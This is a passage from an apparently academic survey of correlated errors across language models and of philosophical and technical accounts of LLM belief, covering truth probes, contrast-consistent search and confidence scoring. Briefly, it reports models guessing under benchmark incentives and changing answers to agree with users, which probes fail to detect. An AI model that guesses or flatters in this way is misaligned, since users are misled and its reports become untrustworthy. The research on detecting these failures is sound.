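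*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) studies models that sort documents for social scientists. It measures overlap as the number of documents two models both misclassify, divided by the number that at least one of them does. Generative models had an average overlap of 0.52 on one dataset, where unrelated errors would give 0.13. RoBERTa, an older type of model that learns the categories from labelled examples, overlapped with them much less, at 0.24 and 0.27 on two tasks. If the documents were simply hard, RoBERTa should have misclassified more of the same ones. The generative models probably have similar preconceptions about what the categories mean, but RoBERTa differs from them in so many ways that we can't tell where those preconceptions come from.

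In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the Hugging Face data, agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. These increases are small compared with the agreement of around 40 percent between models that share neither.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similarly 38 models write. They compressed pairs of answers to 100 open-ended prompts, since two texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together. On all ten benchmarks, models that wrote less alike also chose the same wrong answers less often. The correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers was modest, averaging −0.22, but it remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, the meaning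 of their answers and how likely other models were to choose each wrong option. Similar writing could come from the training text, the fine-tuning or the instructions a company adds, so this measure predicts shared errors but doesn't identify their source.

### The pull of probable text

A more specific explanation is the training objective. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that models should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, because they learn to predict internet text. This should hold even for tasks with a single correct answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant. "Autoregression" means predicting each token from the ones before it.

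"Embers of Autoregression" tested five models on 11 tasks. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of sentences in a simple shift cipher when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. It also did better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal difficulty. It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. In a cipher with the unusual shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

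That answer is fluent English, and Bayes' rule suggests how such mistakes arise. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model decodes the cipher imperfectly and its evidence favours the right sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 50 times as likely to appear in English, the odds become 20 to 50, and the right sentence has only a 29 percent chance. If more careful decoding raised the evidence to 1,000 to 1, that chance would rise to 95 percent. Greater ability would then reduce the influence of probable text but not eliminate it.

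OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before it answers, shows the same pattern. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that its accuracy on the cipher rose from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable. It handled rare tasks far better than earlier models and often did as well on them as on common ones. But when the researchers made the tasks harder, the gap between rare and common versions returned for sorting and the cipher. On some rare tasks, o1 was as accurate as on the common ones but used many more tokens.

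All these models are now old. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a paper on writing better prompts, still reports lower accuracy on rare shifts, but for models of the GPT-4o generation. Its prompts helped most on those shifts, possibly because they spelled out how to continue from Z to A.

The theory predicts that models trained on similar text will find the same cases hard, whoever built them. McCoy and colleagues could test this cleanly because they changed the probability of the answer while keeping the rule the same. They didn't test whether the theory also explains why different models get the same exam questions wrong.

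### A model's own mistakes

Many models also tend to leave their own mistakes uncorrected. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. When the user's message claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, one model explained that the answer is 2. When its own reply already contained "The answer is 3", the model stopped there without correcting it.

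Tsui measures the difference as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in its own reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error from the user}}$$

A model that reached the right answer 28 percent of the time in the first case and 80 percent in the second would have a blind spot of 65 percent. The average blind spot was 64.5 percent across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4 percent.

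The evidence for a cause is unusually good here because Tsui changed the training data. In several common fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on", whereas text generated by reasoning models contains many of them. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76 percent. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3 percent without any training, so the models must often have been able to find the error.

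But Tsui planted most of these errors, and many were obvious. When models saw their own uncorrected mistakes presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. The experiment also can't separate the effect of who wrote an error from the effect of where it appears, because a user's message always gives the model a new turn in which to object. Some of the benefit of a separate checker may come from that new turn, which the original model could also be given.

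## What would it mean for a language model to believe something?

In Tsui's experiment, models often failed to correct mistakes in their own replies that they would have corrected in a user's message. Whether these models believed the right answer all along and failed to act on it depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

The problem is easier to see when a model plays a character. A chatbot will explain that the Sun sets because the Earth turns, but if a user asks it to answer as Aristotle, it will write that the Sun travels around the Earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests experimentally whether models believe what they say in character, but the interpretation of its results depends on what counts as belief.

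### Three accounts of belief

On the most common view, believing a claim means having a certain attitude toward it, roughly that of holding it true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that philosophers interpret this attitude in various ways.

Representationalists think that believing a claim means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in reasoning and action. In a language model, this could be a pattern of activations that marks "the Sun orbits the Earth" as true and that the model uses when it answers. If the activations mark the claim as false but the model writes it anyway, then on this view the model doesn't believe what it wrote.

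Dispositionalists define a belief by what the believer tends to do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes narrow versions of this view, which consider only behaviour and tendencies to form other mental states, from wide versions, which also include tendencies to have conscious experiences. Suppose a model says that the Sun orbits the Earth. On a narrow version, we need to know how the model acts in many other situations. If it still puts the Earth at the centre when a user wants help with a space mission, that is a sign of belief, but if it drops the idea at the first doubt, it was probably acting. On a wide version, we also need to know whether models are conscious.

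Interpretationists treat a belief as a pattern that helps predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, the best-known source of this idea, argued in 1971 that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is often to suppose that it wants to win and knows the position. He called this the intentional stance. In our case, the model might believe that the Sun orbits the Earth, or it might believe the opposite and be trying to play a part. Both hypotheses predict what it writes as Aristotle, but only the second predicts that it will return to modern astronomy when the role-play ends.

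Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B 15 personas, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe on its activations to measure whether it represented claims as true, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one 1. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model almost always identified itself as the character. But the scores of false claims that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, rose by only 0.05. When the researchers replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model often abandoned these claims while staying in character. It defended them 14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for true claims that the character would also have accepted.

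Leaving consciousness aside, this suggests on any of the three accounts that the model was mostly acting. But the internal evidence is less clear than the small rise implies. The false claims ended at 0.43, so they must have started at about 0.38, and the probe never clearly classified these old theories as false.

### Four conditions for a belief inside the model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) takes a mainly representationalist approach for practical reasons. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and change its activations. The paper proposes four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal state should meet before we call it belief-like.

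The first condition is accuracy. The decoded state should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know, such as that Paris is the capital of France. It fails this condition if a probe can't separate such plain truths from plain falsehoods. People can have false beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that interpretation has to start with beliefs we can assume are right. To learn an unknown language, we would assume that its speakers are right about whether it is raining before trying to interpret their views on monetary policy.

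Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because in any set of settled facts, other properties, such as being easy to verify online, correlate with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined a probe that was over 80 percent accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

That probe also failed the second condition, coherence. If a state represents "Paris is in France" as very probable, it should represent the negation as very improbable. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and it should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". For degrees of belief, two of the requirements are

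$$P(\text{not } A) = 1 - P(A) \qquad P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

A state that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation fails the coherence test, because the two should add up to 1. Researchers can run this test without knowing which claims are true, as with Gorbett and colleagues' pairs of claims. But coherence is also too weak by itself. "True according to Aristotle" could be a perfectly coherent property, and a probe might detect it instead of what the model itself treats as true.

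Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A researcher could train a probe on statements about cities and test it on statements about numbers. If the probe does no better than chance on numbers, the internal state it reads doesn't meet the requirement. The model might still track truth in different ways for different subjects, but nobody could use the probe to find out what it believes about a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity from an earlier study, which found that activations encoded truth differently in positive and negative statements, even when both were about cities.

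Finally, the model has to use the state. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper or an apple for a rainy day. Researchers then alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model relied on that state, it should stop recommending the umbrella, and if nothing changes, the state fails the test. But the right effect depends on the model's task. A model playing Aristotle might write the same line about the Sun whatever it believed, so an intervention that had no effect during the role-play would prove little.

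Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four conditions. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed behaviour. Coherence was moderate. When trained on diverse data, the probes found a consistent direction across subjects. These results are better than what Herrmann and Levinstein could report two years earlier, but the moderate coherence leaves room for doubt about what the probes detect.

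### Predicting text

The oldest objection is that a language model has no use for beliefs. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped us reproduce. Similarly, tracking the truth could help a model predict text.

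Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the objection a "redescription fallacy" and add that fine-tuning trains models for more than prediction. They also describe Othello-GPT, the best-known example of a predictor that learned more than sequences. This small transformer was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that probes could read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When researchers changed the activations for a square, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board.

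This shows that training on prediction can produce internal states that represent something and guide the output. It leaves open whether training does the same for ordinary facts. Othello is a tiny world with fixed rules, and later work suggests that even there the model relies on many local rules that sometimes conflict.

### Whose belief would it be?

Shanahan and two colleagues made a subtler objection in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They distinguish the simulator, which is the model together with the procedure that picks its tokens, from the characters it produces. A character can appear to have beliefs, but they consider it inappropriate to ascribe beliefs to the chatbot itself. They say it is "role-play all the way down", so the helpful assistant is a character too. If they are right, a model that speaks as Aristotle has switched from one character to another and has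 no opinions of its own about astronomy.

The small shift in Sturgeon and colleagues' probe scores counts against this, since something about how the model treats facts stayed almost the same when the character changed. But a probe might respond to how plausible a sentence would sound to a modern reader, which would also stay the same. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once a chatbot can send emails.

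In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to leave open whether they are real beliefs. He argues that they belong to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. An Aristotle character in one chat would then be a different quasi-believer from the assistant in another, even if both run on the same weights.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how much the conversation affects a model's answers. They had two models reason about cases, such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case, they sampled five pieces of reasoning and asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers for a single case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. Even so, answers given after one piece of reasoning usually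 helped to predict those given after another. The same weights therefore produced similar opinions, but the text in the context changed them considerably.

### One belief behind many answers?

If rewording a question slightly changes a model's answer, the model may seem to have no settled opinion. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but not enough evidence to say whether models have the stable tendencies to act that beliefs and desires require.

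Smolin and Wilder tested this in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases per setting. One asked for a probability, two for a rating or a range, and 13 for a yes-or-no decision. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed that

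$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The constants α and β are fixed for each question, and only z varies from case to case. If α is 0 and β is 2, a belief of 0.5 gives a 50 percent chance of "yes" and a belief of 0.8 gives a 94 percent chance. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80 and 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

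Some of the questions gave equivalent instructions in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability p of an event was above 20 percent, or be offered a bet that gained four points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. The bet's expected gain is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 20 percent, so the two should lead to the same decisions. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept the bet than to act under the stated threshold. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models compared in detail.

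On the interpretationist account, this is good evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about simple decisions with two possible outcomes. It should persuade a representationalist less, because a short program that estimated a patient's risk and applied a threshold would also pass, and few people would say it believed anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

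### Words without a world

A model that has only processed text has never seen the Sun. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a very clever octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two people on separate islands. When one of them describes a new catapult, the octopus doesn't know what the words refer to.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model is connected to the world, though indirectly. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes the model. They add that a representation doesn't always have to be an effect of the thing it represents. A barometer can indicate a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. They also note that the objection is weaker for models that process images. They have no firm view on the octopus.

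But a causal link may not be enough. Many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it has the function of doing so, because a state without that function could never be wrong. Millière and Buckner describe an argument that next-token prediction may not give a model's states such a function, but fine-tuning that rewards factual accuracy can. On this view, a model's beliefs about the Sun depend on how developers trained it, and a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

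### Having beliefs and reasoning about them

A model's own beliefs are distinct from its ability to keep track of other people's. Suzgun and colleagues tested this ability with questions such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the study, they gave 24 models 13,000 questions. Models from GPT-4o onwards were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that..."), the drop was only 1.6 percent.

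Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. They found that the models often answered whether the claim was true instead of the question they were asked. For "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher on true claims than on false ones, while for "I seriously doubt" it was 14 points lower. When a model's reasoning checked whether the claim was true, it gave the right answer for 25 percent of false claims, compared with 76 percent when it did not. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 percent for verbs such as "believe" and "think".

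These failures therefore don't show that the models lack beliefs. If anything, the models' own view of the facts interferes with their answers to a question about the user. A perfect score wouldn't show that they have beliefs either, because a program could get one by checking whether the same words appear in both sentences.

### What experimenters mean by "belief"

In experiments, a belief is usually a state of the model that represents something as true and guides its answers. Sturgeon and colleagues measure this by combining a probe's score for a claim with how often the model defends the claim and how often it reasons from it. They use "belief" as shorthand, in the spirit of Dennett, and don't claim that models literally have beliefs.

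The definition leaves open whether the probe detects truth or something close to it, such as plausibility. It also leaves open whether the belief belongs to the weights, the conversation or the character, and whether a believer has to be conscious.

The working definition also doesn't say what to conclude when the measures disagree. It requires both behavioral and internal evidence but sets no threshold for either. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained Llama with a more thorough method, which starts from a written account of the character's voice and worldview. The model then defended the character's false claims 62 percent of the time, but the probe scores of those claims rose by only 0.12. The researchers made another version broadly malicious by fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. It defended false claims slightly less often, at 56 percent, but the scores of false claims about historical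 atrocities rose by 0.28. A dispositionalist might find the two models about equally convinced, while a representationalist would see a larger change of belief in the second.

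## How can a model's beliefs be measured?

Under the working definition, evidence that a model believes something must come from both its answers and its activations. Answers are easier to collect and are available even when the model's weights are secret. But a model that writes that Paris is the capital of France may be reacting to the wording of the question, agreeing with a suggestion or guessing, so one answer is weak evidence of belief.

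### Asking again in other words

Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France will say so however the question is worded. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues turned this idea into a test called ParaRel. It has 328 sentence patterns, each with a gap for the model to fill, covering 38 relations such as the one between a country and its capital. Consistency is the share of pairs of patterns for the same relation that produce the same answer. If a model completes five of six wordings with "Paris" and one with "Lyon", the answers agree in 10 of the 15 pairs, so its consistency is 67 percent. BERT-large, a well-known model of the time, reached only about 60 percent.

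A model that wrongly answers "Lyon" to all six wordings would score 100 percent. This is not a flaw in a test of belief, because people also hold stable false beliefs.

Other tests change the meaning of a prompt and check whether the answer changes too. In 2020 Kassner and Schütze reported that BERT tended to fill the gap in "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with the same word, "fly". An association between "birds" and "fly" would explain this, but a belief about birds would not. Researchers can also ask a model about the logical consequences of a belief. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should accept that Paris is in France and reject the claim that Lyon is the capital. Failures on these questions are harder to interpret, since people also overlook what follows from their beliefs.

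### How confident is the model?

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tried this on several scales, but the numbers were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. A method from Kadavath and colleagues (2022) worked much better. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct and reads the probability of the token "True". This probability is called P(True).

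Another method is to ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as one answer, so in 2023 Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread. If six answers out of ten name Volvo, three BMW and one Stellantis, the entropy is

$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

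Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of zero. Low entropy suggests that the model is confident, but it may still be wrong, since it could repeat a popular misconception every time.

These methods can give very different results for the same model. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The probability that Gemma would write "BMW" was 0.761, and for "Volvo" it was 0.012. Yet P(True) was almost the same for both, at 0.941 for "BMW" and 0.926 for "Volvo".

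### When "yes" looks like belief

Gemma's P(True) was 93 percent for Volvo, the right answer, but it was just as high for BMW, so testing Volvo alone would have overstated the model's confidence in the right answer. Gemma seems to have accepted several answers that sounded plausible, though not every answer, since P(True) for Stellantis was close to zero.

Suppose a model says "yes" to 95 percent of true claims and 85 percent of false ones. A test with only true claims would make it look very knowledgeable, although it says "yes" to true claims only 10 percentage points more often than to false ones. A test therefore needs false claims too, and they should sound as plausible as the true ones.

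Researchers can also ask a model about a claim and its negation. If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 for the claim and 0.8 for the negation, a corrected degree of belief in the claim is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.8, which is 0.55, only slightly above even. This correction removes a bias that raises both probabilities equally, but not one that depends on how the sentence sounds.

### Why models guess

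In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and three colleagues argue that both training and grading encourage guessing. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones that rarely appear in its training text. According to their analysis, if 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

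Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues suggest announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

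which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60 percent sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, deducts one point for a wrong answer and nothing for declining. This corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The test also reports what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

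$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, gets 150 wrong and declines to answer the other 150, its hallucination rate is 50 percent, although only 15 percent of its responses are wrong.

In late 2026 the lowest rate was 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and a net score of 67. The difference between the two implies that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21 percent it didn't get right. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. The small model LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest, 8 percent.

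A wrong answer from a model that often guesses is therefore weak evidence of a false belief.

### Training a truth probe

With access to the weights, researchers can look for signs of belief in the activations. They usually train a probe, and *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers pair each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, preferably a mistake the model has made itself. They run each pair through the model and save the activations at the last token in every layer. For each layer, they then fit a classifier

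$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where h is the list of activations, w a list of weights of the same length and b a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for incorrect ones. A second set of questions shows which layer works best, and a third, which played no part in either step, provides the final result.

*LUMOS* reports the probe's average score on correct answers. By itself this figure has the same weakness as a test with only true claims, because a probe that gave high scores to everything would also do well.

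In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used a simpler method, subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference, (2, 0), is the direction from false to true. To classify a new statement with activations (2.5, 4), we multiply each activation by the matching entry of the direction and add the results, which gives 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5. The same calculation for the point halfway between the two averages, (2, 1), gives 4. Since 5 is greater than 4, the probe classifies the statement as true. The second activation has no effect because its average is the same for true and false statements.

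A probe should also work on statements unlike those it was trained on. Marks and Tegmark found that probes often transferred from one subject to another, such as from city locations to Spanish translations. But probes can fail on negated sentences, as Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier test showed. A probe trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" may have learned only that the words go together, which is still the case when "not" is added. In 2024 Bürger and colleagues traced the failure to a second direction, along which true and false swap places when a sentence is negated. Training a probe on both affirmative and negated sentences helps it separate the two directions.

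*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer more widely, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. It used statements that were true by definition, in fact, in logic, in fiction or in ethics. Probes were measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing. Probes trained on one of the five types worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the types together, including these cases, did well on every one. So a general direction existed, but training on one type had not found it. Even the broadly trained probe could miss a new type of lie.

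*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that probes also become less reliable after superficial changes in wording or format, even on questions the model usually answers correctly. The inconsistency that ParaRel found in answers may therefore begin in the activations.

### Finding truth without labels

An ordinary probe is trained on examples that people have labeled, so it may learn what people consider true instead of what the model considers true. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no labels. It relies instead on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true.

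The researcher writes each question in two versions, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and saves the activations for both. The next step is to subtract the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and likewise for "no". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which of the two words the text contains. A probe then assigns each version a probability, and training reduces the average of this loss over all the pairs:

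$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\left(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right)^2$$

The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that commits to neither version:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First part | Second part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

For the first row, the probe's final estimate is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85. The probabilities in the middle row are perfectly coherent but give no information about the answer, which is why the formula needs its second part. The last row shows a yes-bias and has by far the highest loss.

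Swapping the first row's values to 0.2 and 0.9 gives the same loss. The method can therefore find a direction that separates true from false without showing which end is true, so the researcher has to determine that another way.

Burns and colleagues tested their method on six models and ten sets of questions. On average, it was 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to answer wrongly.

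But properties other than truth can also satisfy the formula. In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to each question. A probe could then reach zero loss without learning anything about the answers, by assigning 1 and 0 to the two versions of every "Banana" question and 0 and 1 to those of every "Shed" question. In their experiments, probes often picked up the added word. When the text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, they often picked up her opinion instead of the truth. The researchers also proved that any property that divides the questions into two groups can satisfy the formula. So the method finds a property that is consistent under negation, but other evidence is needed to show that this property is belief.

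### What else could a probe be reading?

Labelled probes have a similar problem, because correct answers usually differ from incorrect ones in ways besides correctness. For example, the model is more likely to endorse a correct answer.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) set out to separate correctness from endorsement. Four models answered questions about maths and film actors, and in a separate turn each model judged whether its answer was correct. Lu trained probes on correctness alone and compared how they ranked wrong answers that the model had endorsed and right answers that it had rejected. The probes ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher in all eight tests in which they were trained on one subject and tested on the other, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.87.

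This is a problem for detecting errors but useful for measuring belief, because a belief is what the model takes to be true. However, Lu points out that endorsement could reflect how familiar or fluent an answer sounds. The test also included only cases where the model was fairly sure of its judgement, and no model had more than 14 billion weights.

A probe may also detect whether a model is recalling anything at all. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of false answer. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city. If it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has probably made up a place. To sort the errors, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the output changed. They counted an error as one of association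 if the change was at least as large as the average change for correct answers.

In Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods separated made-up answers from correct ones with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For errors of association, the range was 0.48 to 0.69. After being trained to decline when it was about to make an error, the model declined 82 percent of the time for made-up answers but only 33 percent for errors of association. These methods can therefore detect fairly well whether a model has some relevant information, but they are poor at detecting whether that information supports the answer.

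In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a probe detects anything specific to the model. They trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on another model's activations often did this about as well as probes on the model's own, partly because two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of maths questions. Where only one of the two was right, probes on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions and none on maths. Much of the apparent self-knowledge may therefore be information about how hard the question is.

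Researchers can use synthetic facts to control what a model has had a chance to learn. In *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, Suslov (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on invented biographies until it correctly answered all 384 questions in a sample of the training data. A classifier then used the model's activations to predict whether a question concerned biographies the model had seen, biographies it had not seen, or both. The classifier was right about 70 to 75 percent of the time when the biographies were all seen or all unseen, but only about half the time when they were mixed. It was therefore hard to tell from the activations which facts the model had learned, even though it recalled the sample perfectly.

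### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. One condition for information to count as a belief is that the model uses it. Researchers test this by changing the activations and observing how the output changes, if at all.

Marks and Tegmark had models label statements as true or false. When they shifted the activations of false statements along the truth direction, the models tended to label them as true, and shifting true statements the other way tended to make the models label them as false. The direction computed from the difference between the average activations of true and false statements changed the labels more than the one from logistic regression, even though the two methods were about equally accurate as probes. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the information the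 probe detects.

Ying and colleagues tried this on 1,024 ordinary factual questions. For each, they measured the ratio of the probability Llama 3.1 8B assigned to the right answer to the probability it assigned to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Shifting the activations along directions that detect one type of truth raised the logarithm of this ratio by an average of 0.05, which is an increase of about 5% in the ratio. The general direction, which detected every type, lowered the logarithm by 0.07. One explanation is that the probe assembled the general direction as a mixture, while the model relies on narrower directions. Even the directions that helped had small effects, and they did almost nothing when the model initially favoured the wrong answer.

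### Do the readings hold under pressure?

A model hardly believes a claim if it stops accepting it when the surrounding text changes. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models about true statements, first on their own and then after 100 statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. After the invented statements, the median model stopped accepting about half of the claims it had accepted about where cities are. Statements about familiar fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom, had less effect, with models withdrawing 17 to 27 percent of accepted claims.

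Probe readings changed much less, by under 2 percent for cities. The team measured this change by labelling the invented statements as true and retraining the probe on the same activations. They never took probe readings from models that had just read about Norminsk. The small change therefore shows that the probe is robust to different labels, but it doesn't show that the models kept their beliefs when misleading text changed their answers.

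Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing this. Suppose a model finds "Oslo is in Norway" very probable but hasn't ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden". Its belief about Oslo may be fragile, and the first probability alone wouldn't show it. For each claim P that a model accepts, they used a probe to estimate how probable P remains given another claim x that the model doesn't reject. The stability of P is

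$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of claims } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of claims } x}$$

where t is the lowest probability of any claim the model accepts. If P stays above the threshold for 176 of 200 other claims, its stability is 0.88. That was the typical average for claims about cities, compared with 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for definitions of words.

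The researchers then compared pairs of claims that a model gave about the same probability, and challenged its answers three times. The probability of the original answer moved more for the less stable claim in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was clearly above zero in only 11 of these, so the measure probably detects something real but predicts individual models' behaviour poorly.

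The probabilities were also rarely coherent. At most 0.21 percent of pairs of claims exactly satisfied a version of the laws of probability that allows claims to be neither true nor false. The violations were mostly small. Making the probabilities coherent typically meant changing each one by 1.5 percentage points for cities and 6.2 for definitions.

### Facts that models hold but don't say

If a probe ranks the right answer first and the model says something else, the model may know more than it says. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to score correct answers above incorrect ones:

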